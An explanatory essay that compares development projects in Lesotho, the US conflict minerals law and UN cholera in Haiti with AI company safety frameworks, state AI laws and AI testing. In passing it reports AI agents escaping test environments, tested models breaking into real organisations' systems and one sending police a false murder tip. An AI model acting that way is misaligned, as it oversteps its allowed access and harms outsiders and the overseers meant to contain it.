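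Ferguson found that the owners had good reasons not to sell. A miner's wife and relatives could make claims on his cash, but he could keep his cattle until he was too old for the mines, so even a cow too thin to make good beef was useful as a pension. He could also lend animals to neighbours, who then owed him support. Custom let a household turn cash into cattle but discouraged selling cattle except in an emergency. The planners could have learned this from any herder, and one Astral Codex Ten reader from a farming background guessed as much on reading about the unsold herds, because "cattle are wealth".

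The project fenced off pasture for an association of farmers who agreed to keep improved animals, and everybody else lost grazing land they were used to sharing. People cut the fence, and somebody burned down the association manager's office.

### What the road carried

The project did build a road to the capital and a headquarters with offices and housing. The road was meant to carry farm produce out, but it also made it easier to bring in food that competed with local crops. The government then made Thaba-Tseka the centre of a new district and moved in officials and police, and soldiers could use the new road too. This mattered politically because the ruling party had kept power in 1970 by annulling an election it was losing, and it faced armed opponents by the end of the decade.

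Ferguson does not claim that anybody planned this. He argues that an agency tends to see only the problems that a project could solve. It would have little to offer a country described as a source of cheap labour for South African mines, so it described Lesotho as short of roads, tools and training. Thought Provokers' *Practicing "Development" (Ferguson, 1990)* quotes his conclusion that such projects fail on their own terms but regularly bring about "the expansion and entrenchment of bureaucratic state power". He calls these unplanned results "instrument effects", a term that the University of Manchester's *Two contrasting anthropological approaches to development* also discusses. The machine of his title extends the state's power while making it seem that nobody has made a political decision.

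### How far the argument goes

A bolder version of the thesis is harder to defend. In *Humanity interview with James Ferguson, pt. 1* (2013), Gilman and Ticktin summarized the book as arguing that extending state power is the hidden function of development, and that this explains why agencies continue despite endless failures. But a side effect explains why a practice survives only if someone who benefits from it keeps the practice going. Agencies might also continue because their staff need new projects, or because some of their projects work. Evidence from a single district can't show which explanation is right. More government can also help the people who get it, for example by bringing a clinic or a post office.

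Some Astral Codex Ten readers dismissed the case as outdated and anecdotal. One pointed out that development economists have recognized for decades that political and legal institutions matter. Three economists won the 2024 Nobel prize for showing how institutions affect prosperity. But a project team can accept that institutions matter and still not ask herders why they keep thin cows. The PlayPump campaign made a similar mistake 30 years after Thaba-Tseka.

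One reader commented that factories later did well in Lesotho because people were already used to leaving home for wages and preferred a factory to a mine. If so, Ferguson was right about the economy, but outsiders who described it correctly could still do some good. The same reader proposed that planners' confidence should "match the level of force". Somebody who offers a voluntary trade doesn't need to know much, because the other side can refuse, but the people who lost their pasture to the fence could not.

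### Form without function

In *Building State Capability* (2017), the development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock describe another way reforms fail. An organization can copy the visible form of a working institution, such as its laws, departments and procedures, without being able to do what that institution does. They call this "isomorphic mimicry", after harmless snakes that have the colouring of venomous ones. Such copies survive because outsiders reward the visible form. Andrews cites Uganda, whose anti-corruption laws once scored 99 out of 100 on an international index while corruption remained common.

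An organization that breaks its rules may have tried honestly to follow them and failed, so breaking them does not prove mimicry. Mimicry is more likely if the rules make little difference to what people do but still win the organization money or approval. The best time to check is when following a rule would mean giving up something the organization wants, because a promise that hasn't been tested gives little evidence either way.

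Andrews and his colleagues also warn against "premature load bearing", which means giving a new institution a task so demanding that the institution fails before it can grow stronger. A new court may handle small disputes well and still collapse when it has to try a president.

### How a safety framework is meant to work

A safety framework is an AI company's set of rules for itself. In its original form it worked roughly like this:

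1. The company names a danger, such as a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for the ability that would make it real.
2. It tests new models for that ability.
3. When a model reaches the threshold, the company must have stricter safeguards in place. These might be filters that block dangerous answers, or better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
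4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company stops training or does not release the model.
5. It publishes enough for outsiders to judge whether it kept its word.

The promise to stop is the most burdensome part of a company's safety commitments. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, said its system of safety levels implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. The policy described the lower levels in detail but left the higher ones largely blank, to be filled in later.

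Early advocates wanted companies to base decisions about building larger models on test results rather than general hope or fear. Anthropic also expected its policy to influence other companies and governments. In a February 2026 post announcing a rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) calls this its theory of change and gives an unusually frank account of how it turned out.

| What Anthropic hoped in 2023 | What it reported in February 2026 |
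|---|---|
| The policy would make staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model | It did, most clearly with filters against help with chemical and biological weapons |
| Other companies would adopt similar policies | OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months |
| Evidence that a model had reached a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act | This mostly did not happen, because the evidence was ambiguous |
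| Governments would help once safeguards became too hard for one company | Governments moved slowly and gave priority to competitiveness and growth |

Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the biological risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials with people might have settled the question, but by the time a trial finished, more powerful models were available.

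The co-author of the original proposal is more pessimistic in *Have we already lost?*, written two months later. Most companies that followed Anthropic wrote weaker or vaguer policies, many of which don't mention withdrawing a model. The author thinks that even Anthropic's policy has become much less strict than the proposal, and that xAI has plausibly already broken its own, but doesn't explain how xAI did so.

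### What the companies promise now

The old policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still the current version on the company's website on 2 December. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if only the careful companies stopped, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

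Anthropic still makes one firm promise to delay. If it has a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This commits the company to stop only when it would lose the least by doing so. In other situations it would "strongly consider" a pause.

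The policy is stricter about disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and at least 200 employees must see the unredacted text. Under some conditions, outside experts with no financial interest in the company must review the report and publish their findings. But the chief executive and one designated officer normally make the final decision.

Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI board member, led the rewrite at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that the company could always revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A commenter on the post replied that the text read as unconditional,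 and that Anthropic employees had not described the commitment as conditional on rivals when the two sides talked. Both can be right about the text, but readers remembered the promise better than the warning, and Anthropic benefited from that for more than two years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments.

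OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added conditions about competitors earlier. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed further work on a model only if safeguards kept its risk below the top level, Critical. In April 2025 the company added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That same year Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on others across the field adopting similar ones.

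OpenAI was revising its safety framework again, Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company held that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run using reinforcement learning continues, but it was still working out how to make this a rule.

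### Two thresholds crossed in 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra and halted any that did not meet new controls, such as isolated test environments and monitoring of every run in which the model acted on its own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, suggests this may be the first time a leading developer slowed down because of what its own AI could do. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold, and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it.

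This is the best evidence that a framework can do more than look good. The controls took OpenAI time and money, and the new monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing needs. But they came late, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the announcement. The Financial Times also reported that the company had disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

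Anthropic's threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. One way to reach it is for progress to double in speed, probably because of automation, compared with what the company would expect without much help from AI. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, one year would bring two years' gain, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

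Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. In the policy's example, that would be a gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold, but a difference this small is a weak basis for deciding whether a company must change course.

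On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market launch, Anthropic disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that this has an advantage, because by the time test results show an acceleration, the research behind it has already happened. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts, some of which Anthropic has withheld, saying they could help other AI developers.

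Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. It plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, to do ambitious security research, and to publish its findings subject to outside review. In the filing, the company added that it was still "evaluating the implications".

Under the earlier policy, crossing a threshold of this kind would have required safeguards from levels that Anthropic had left largely undefined. In February the company warned that some of these safeguards might be impossible without help from others. Without them, it would have had to stop, invent easier safeguards or change the policy. It changed the policy nine months before announcing that it had crossed the threshold. The definition of the threshold also changed, so it is not certain that the old policy would have forced a pause.

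Anthropic had already made a smaller change of this kind. According to its list of revisions, on 14 May 2025 it amended its security standard for more dangerous models so that the standard no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. It began applying the standard the same month.

### What the frameworks achieved

Anthropic introduced filters against help with chemical and biological weapons to comply with its own policy. The filters took work to develop, and they can block dangerous answers, which a written policy cannot do by itself. Company policies like this one also made it normal for developers to test for dangerous abilities before release and publish the results. Lawmakers built on these policies, and California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish similar frameworks.

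Companies have also checked their own performance. After the first year, Anthropic reported several lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. More recently, it built an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters. Its goal was for the system to match the outside researchers it rewards for finding such flaws, and it judged that the system did. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached this goal almost three months early.

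Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that good practices spread through competition for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in that practice. Cheap or popular practices could plausibly spread this way, but competition for staff gives rivals much less reason to copy a long pause, which would lose them customers. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither possible nor desirable, but he now wants laws to limit its speed.

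The leading companies' record does not fit form without function very well, since their frameworks changed what they built, and one slowed a major model. But the function became narrower. A policy meant to stop a company when its safeguards fell behind now mainly requires it to report, invite review and explain itself. Mimicry is a more plausible charge against companies that copied the format without saying when they would withdraw a model, but there is less evidence about them.

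### Politics and incentives

The planners in Lesotho did not understand how people there lived, whereas the people who designed safety frameworks knew AI companies from the inside. They understood that a company which stopped alone would lose ground, as Anthropic's warning that it might revise its commitments shows. But they overestimated how far a good example could overcome that incentive. It was enough to spread testing and filters, which a company could adopt and still keep up with its competitors, but not a promise to stop while those competitors continued.

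Their larger mistake was about politics. They expected that by the time safeguards became too expensive for one company, clear test results would have persuaded governments to impose them on everyone. The results were not clear, and governments, led by the United States, turned towards competition. That left voluntary commitments to do what a law was meant to do. Some of this was bad luck, since nobody in 2023 could be sure who would win the next American election. But the most demanding part of the plan depended on governments, which the designers knew less well than their own companies.

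Ferguson's charge fits how the frameworks operate better than it fits what their designers say they want. How much danger the public should accept from AI is a political question, but Anthropic turns it into a determination about rates of progress that two people normally approve. The public cannot refuse the risk, just as the herders could not refuse the fence. Yet Anthropic's policy also states that, ideally, third parties would decide which companies must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough, whereas the World Bank's planners never suggested that anyone else should judge their project.

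## The US conflict minerals law, and campaigns for AI legislation

An AI company can drop a voluntary promise that becomes expensive, so many safety advocates campaign for laws, and several American states have passed them since 2025. Laws won by campaigners can do harm, however. In 2010, American activists won a law that they hoped would stop electronics companies from financing war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Buyers responded by avoiding most of the region's mines, including many that no armed group controlled, and more infants probably died in nearby villages.

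### How campaigners won Section 1502

The eastern DRC has gold and the "3Ts" (tin, tantalum and tungsten), which are used in phones and computers. Most of its miners are artisanal, meaning they work for themselves with simple tools. A 2007 estimate put their number at about 785,000. Militias or army units were present at roughly half the mines, where they mostly taxed or extorted the miners.

Two advocacy groups, the Enough Project and Global Witness, led the lobbying to cut off this income. Their theory of change was that companies would trace their minerals and buy from clean mines, militias would lose money, and the fighting would subside. Members of Congress proposed a Congo Conflict Minerals Act in April 2009. A revised version became Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a Wall Street reform law that President Obama signed in July 2010. Barney Frank, one of the law's sponsors, wanted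 to "cut off funding to people who kill people".

Section 1502 did not ban any purchase. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, to write a disclosure rule. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014. A company has to take up to three steps:

1. Work out whether its products need any of the four minerals.
2. Make a reasonable inquiry into which country the minerals came from.
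3. If they may have come from the DRC or a neighbouring country, trace the supply chain, find out whether armed groups benefited, and file a report.

The rule also made companies declare which products they had not found to be "DRC conflict free", until an appeals court ruled that this violated their freedom of speech.

### Buyers left before the rule existed

The DRC supplied about 15 percent of the world's tantalum ore and very little of its tin, tungsten or gold. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) points out that many companies found it easier to buy elsewhere than to document a complicated supply chain and risk public shaming. In 2011 two industry coalitions, whose members included Apple, HP and Nokia, stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their minerals did not fund the conflict. A Malaysian smelter that had bought up to 80 percent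 of the eastern DRC's tin then left. Some Chinese companies kept buying, but at a steep discount.

Meanwhile, Congolese President Joseph Kabila imposed his own ban on artisanal mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, officially to deal with conflict minerals.

The political scientist Seay wrote in *What's Wrong with Dodd-Frank 1502?* that the law, known locally as "Obama's Law", had led to a de facto ban on Congolese mineral exports before the SEC had put it into effect. She estimated that between tens of thousands and 2 million miners were out of work, a range too wide to have come from an actual count.

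### Infant deaths near the mines

*Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) uses a health survey from 2013 and 2014 in which mothers reported all their children's births and deaths. The paper covers 7,697 infants born between 2007 and 2012. Of the 201 villages in the survey, 23 were within 20 km of a 3T mine and inside the zone that buyers avoided. The economists compared the change in infant deaths in those villages with the change in villages near 3T mines outside the zone, and in villages inside the zone but far from such mines. This "triple difference" extends the method behind the study of wells in Barisal. It is supposed to remove the effects of anything that affected the whole zone or all 3T mining villages.

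Before the law, 60 of every 1,000 infants in the 23 villages died before their first birthday. The main estimate is that the law added 86 deaths per 1,000, an increase of 143 percent.

That figure is probably too high. Outside the zone, mineral prices were rising and infant deaths near 3T mines fell by about 60 per 1,000 relative to other villages. The estimate assumes that the 23 villages would otherwise have seen the same fall, which would have left almost no infant deaths there, since their rate started at 60 per 1,000. Compared only with other villages inside the zone, deaths in the 23 villages rose by 26 per 1,000, or 43 percent. This is still a large increase, although it is based on a small number of villages.

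Lost income is a plausible cause. Mothers near the avoided mines were 18 percentage points less likely to sleep under a mosquito net than the trend elsewhere would predict, and they also seem to have received less prenatal care. Deaths did not rise near gold mines, where work continued, but did rise near 3T mines with no armed group. Armed groups were present at only about a third of the zone's 213 3T mines, so most of the mines that buyers avoided were not the law's target.

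Some of this harm may have come from Kabila's ban. Parker and colleagues treat the law, the ban and the boycott as a single shock, because they think the law triggered the other two. Seay also argues that neither would have happened without the law. Other scholars suspect that the government imposed the ban to clear unlicensed miners off land where industrial companies held concessions. The boycott probably did much of the damage, because most children born in 2011 and 2012 never lived under the ban, and the increase in deaths remains large when the economists leave out all births in 2010. Some families may still have been poorer because of the ban, however.

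### Violence around gold mines

Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, made the first careful test of the law's effect on violence, and found that the law increased it in the first two years. They suggest that militias which could no longer tax miners of tin, tantalum and tungsten turned to robbing civilians or fighting over gold. Gold is easy to smuggle, and most of it went to jewellers in the Middle East and Asia, to whom the law did not apply.

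Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2,282 mines instead of 659 and extended it to 2015. They compared 27 territories that the law and the ban targeted with 43 others. In targeted territories, the chance of a battle in a given month rose by 1.2 percentage points for every ten gold mines. The average targeted territory had about 47 gold mines, so its chance rose by 5.6 points from an earlier average of about 13 percent, a 44 percent increase. By the same calculation, the chance of looting rose by 51 percent and the chance of violence against civilians by 28 percent. Looting may have fallen slightly around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines.

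Such comparisons can miss harm that spreads into the comparison territories. *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (Bloem, 2023) therefore looked at the DRC and its neighbours as a whole. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, the paper found that the probability of conflict in the DRC roughly doubled through 2016.

Congress had ordered GAO to review the disclosure rule regularly. The last of these reviews, *Conflict Minerals* (2024), covers the period to 2022. It found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern DRC, and some evidence that violence had spread around small gold mines. The SEC disputed parts of the analysis, and GAO made changes that did not materially alter the result. *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) estimated that violent events became 69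 percent more likely in targeted territories with an average number of gold mines, and found no measurable effect from 3T mines. This is hardly independent confirmation, because at least one of the researchers worked at GAO and the two analyses use the same period and very similar methods.

Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) provide the best contrary evidence in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares and compared conflict before and after companies began to file reports in 2014. In mining areas of the DRC and its neighbours, conflicts fell by about 35 percent relative to other areas. Within the eastern DRC, conflicts fell in territories with many 3T mines, and there was weak evidence that they rose in territories with a lot of gold.

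Rockmore and colleagues object that the "before" years in this comparison start in 2010, when buyers were already leaving. Both studies could be right if violence rose after 2010 and then partly subsided as companies learned to trace their suppliers. But Rockmore and colleagues find no change around 2014 in their own data. The studies come closest to agreeing on gold, and none of them shows that the law made gold-mining areas safer.

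### The campaigners' defence

The campaigners measure success differently. The Enough Project's *Progress and Challenges on Conflict Minerals* credits the law and related reforms with a major reduction in the number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines controlled by armed groups or the army. More than 75 percent of the world's smelters and refiners for those three minerals and gold had passed outside audits. Before the law, there was no way to certify a clean mine. In an earlier report, the Enough Project wrote that miners it interviewed supported the law as a way to escape armed groups and eventually earn more.

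An organization that lobbied for a law may be biased about whether miners like it, but UN investigators and a 2017 State Department cable, both of which GAO cites, support the claim about 3T mines. The law therefore seems to have reduced militias' access to these mines, which was an intermediate step in its theory of change. The next step failed because militias could also live off gold, roadblocks, looting and the charcoal trade, and many had formed over land, ethnic tensions or politics. In a 2014 open letter, 70 academics and experts complained that the campaign "fundamentally misunderstands the relationship between minerals and conflict".

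Local knowledge was available, since any miner could have explained what would happen to his family if the buyers left. The charge of saviour framing also has some merit. Ben Radley, a researcher who signed the letter, said in Foreign Policy's *How Dodd-Frank Is Failing Congo* that miners were "paying to ease the consciences of Western consumers". Congress did receive feedback, in 17 GAO reports, but the rule was still in force when the last one appeared. In 2023, an estimated 62 percent of the companies that had investigated their supply chains could not tell where their minerals came from.

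The law probably backfired for infants near the avoided mines and for people around gold mines. Parker and colleagues don't conclude that every such law must backfire. They suggest more precise certification, and health care and income support for the villages that would lose money.

### From a warning to an AI law

The campaign for AI laws also began with a public warning. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The following February, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill, SB 1047, which the center's lobbying arm co-sponsored.

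SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and the state could have sued them if such harm occurred. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

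A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. New York narrowed its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

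| Measure | Main demands on developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plans, the ability to shut a model down, outside audits, no release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
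| RAISE Act, New York | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Three federal proposals | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, evaluations of models, and government power to block dangerous ones; other demands differ by bill | None is law |

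The final RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers. Its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

Some of the stricter demands have since returned. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Three federal proposals go further, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of any advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with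 one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder because it sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws.

### What the laws have changed

There is little evidence so far on whether the AI laws have changed what companies do. California's SB 53 has applied for only eleven months, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect. The leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 applied, so their continuing to publish them is not evidence that the law changed their behavior.

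The main difference is that a company in California can now face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated its framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Before SB 53, such a complaint could embarrass a company, but the state had no comparable ground for a fine.

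SB 53 stops a company from quietly ignoring its commitments. However, the company still writes the framework, and it may weaken a commitment as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

### The backlash

Opponents of these laws have organized quickly. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million to spend on elections. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

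Others have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Some campaigners have faced legal demands. During a lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, reported that a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena at home. In it, OpenAI demanded his private messages with legislators about the bill. OpenAI replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that the company wanted to know who was funding the group. That could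 justify questions about funding, but it is harder to see why a lawsuit over OpenAI's corporate structure required messages about a state bill.

Safety campaigners caused only part of this. The proposed ten-year ban also covered state laws on subjects such as deepfakes and discrimination, and most industries lobby against rules that cost them money. But the attack on Bores and the demand for messages about SB 53 were clearly responses to frontier AI legislation and the people who promoted it.

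### Two warnings about seeking influence

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Ngo argues that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", by which he means that its strategies tend to require money, government jobs and influence over AI companies, not that its members are selfish. He adds that societies have strong defences against groups that gather power, and recommends that the field pay more attention to legitimacy, for instance by informing the public, and to competence.

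The backlash fits this argument, because OpenAI appeals to a widespread suspicion of well-funded groups with hidden aims when it asks who pays its critics. But the companies would probably have opposed SB 1047 no matter who sponsored it, because of the costs and legal risks. Ngo's advice also supports campaigning in public, since he is most worried about influence that people have not had a chance to accept or reject.

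In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), an essay in Palladium magazine, Ben Landau-Taylor warns instead that governments convinced of AI's enormous power may want to build it first, which would speed up the race. The atomic bomb is a precedent. In 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and hinted that Germany was interested. His letter helped to start the American atomic programme. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match or exceed people at most mental work.

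This danger is real, but it is hard to say how much safety advocates add to it. Governments also hear about AI's power from companies that want investment and defence contracts, and officials would have noticed products like ChatGPT even if safety campaigners had said nothing.

The record of ControlAI, a London nonprofit, is some evidence against Landau-Taylor's prediction. Between late 2024 and May 2025, it briefed more than 70 members of Britain's Parliament and devolved legislatures, and told them directly that AI could cause human extinction. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had publicly supported ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

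This is a weaker test than it looks. Most of the supporters were backbenchers or peers, who do not decide military programmes, and Britain has less reason than the United States or China to think it could win a race. People who agree to a briefing may be more sympathetic than their colleagues, and signing a statement commits them to little. In a theory of change, the briefings were an output and the signatures an early outcome. The signatures show that lawmakers can take the warning seriously without wanting to race, but not that a president or a general would react the same way.

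Open campaigning also leaves the decision to voters and their representatives, at least where the people affected can vote. Californians can vote out the legislators who passed SB 53. Congolese miners had no say in electing the Congress that passed Section 1502, and people outside the United States likewise have no say in electing the state legislators who decide how safe the leading AI models have to be.

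### Avoidance and displacement

The side effects of AI legislation observed so far are political. Campaign money, subpoenas and attempts to override state laws have followed the bills, and the bills became weaker. The two effects that did the most harm in the DRC were buyers avoiding the region and militias moving to gold. Both have possible equivalents in AI, but these are still mostly predictions.

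Buyers could abandon the eastern DRC because they hardly needed its minerals. An AI company can likewise withhold products from a less important market. In 2024 Meta withheld an image-interpreting model from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation. Leaving California would be much harder for a developer, because staff, investors and customers are there. OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, but the governor vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested.

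The danger could also shift to developers and uses that the laws don't cover, as violence in the DRC shifted to gold mines. A company abroad, or one with less than $500 million in revenue, might build a dangerous model. A large developer might keep its most dangerous model for internal use, though California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from such use.

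It will be hard to tell whether any of this is happening. Researchers could study Section 1502 because records of battles in the DRC went back years before the law, but they had to account for a new local monitoring project, which was the only source for 6 percent of recorded violence in the eastern DRC in 2017 and 38 percent a year later. California began collecting incident reports from AI companies only when SB 53 took effect, so it has no comparable count from before the law. If the number of reports rises, the cause could be more dangerous models or better reporting.

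## Cholera in Haiti, and harm to outsiders from AI testing

In October 2010, sewage from a United Nations peacekeeping base contaminated a river in Haiti and started a cholera epidemic that killed up to 10,000 people. The UN took six years to apologize, and the victims never had their claims heard. AI safety work can also affect people who never agreed to take part, most directly when developers and governments test what a model can do. In 2026, models under test broke into the systems of several real organizations, and a model doing practice tasks on live websites sent the police a false tip about a murder. The harm was tiny compared with the epidemic, but the people affected also needed someone to tell them about it and a way to seek redress.

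### How cholera reached Haiti

UN troops had been in Haiti since 2004, and the mission grew after an earthquake devastated the country in January 2010. Cholera spreads mainly through water that contains infected faeces. *Implications of the Introduction of Cholera to Haiti* (Dowell and Braden, 2011) says nobody had documented the disease there for at least several generations.

*The 2010 Cholera Outbreak in Haiti*, a review of the scientific evidence, traces the disease's route. On 8 October, troops from Nepal began moving into a camp 2 km south of the town of Mirebalais. Their sewage got into a stream that feeds the Artibonite, Haiti's major river. The first case appeared in Mirebalais on 12 October. Reporters soon showed that the camp was disposing of its sewage improperly, and by 27 October there were rumours that the troops were to blame.

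A French and Haitian team tested this suspicion by building a database of daily cases and looking for groups of cases too close together in place and time to be due to chance. *Understanding the Cholera Epidemic, Haiti* (Piarroux, Barrais and colleagues, 2011) reports that the earliest cluster, from 16 to 19 October, was near Mirebalais, next to a UN camp with poor sanitation. The next cluster was along the Artibonite. Communes on the coastal plain had almost five times the risk of others.

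The main rival theory was that cholera bacteria already lived in Haiti's coastal waters and had multiplied after the earthquake. In that case, patients would probably have carried a variety of strains. *Recent Clonal Origin of Cholera in Haiti* (Ali, Chen and colleagues, 2011) compared 187 samples of the bacterium from 16 patients and found hardly any differences, which pointed to a single source. Later studies compared whole genomes. *Molecular source attribution*, a review of how scientists use genetic data to trace infections, reports that three samples from Nepalese carriers and three from Haitians were nearly identical.

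Some people doubted this at first. In an exchange of letters by Pun, Piarroux and colleagues (2011), Pun, a doctor at an infectious disease hospital in Nepal, confirmed that the country had 72 cases of cholera that autumn, with a peak shortly before the troops left, but he thought similar timing was not enough to blame them. That was reasonable about timing alone, but timing, location and genetics together make another explanation unlikely.

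The epidemic caused more than 250,000 cases in its first six months and over 800,000 by 2018, or about one Haitian in twelve. *Cholera in the Time of MINUSTAH*, a study of Haitians' experiences named after the UN mission's French acronym, warns that the official figures may be too low because some areas had little testing. The mission clearly backfired for the people who fell ill, but the cholera evidence can't show whether Haiti as a whole would have been better off without peacekeepers.

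### The victims' claims against the UN

UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed four scientists to investigate. In May 2011 they concluded that human waste had carried a South Asian strain of cholera into the river, but they attributed the outbreak to a "confluence of circumstances" and blamed no person or group. Two years later, the same scientists wrote that people from the UN base were the most likely source.

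In November 2011, Haitian and American human rights lawyers filed claims with the UN on behalf of about 5,000 victims. They asked for clean water and sanitation, a public apology, and compensation of $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each person who fell ill. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a commission to hear claims against the mission, but the UN had never set one up, in Haiti or anywhere else. After 15 months, the UN's lawyers replied that the claims were "not receivable" because they would involve a review of political and policy matters.

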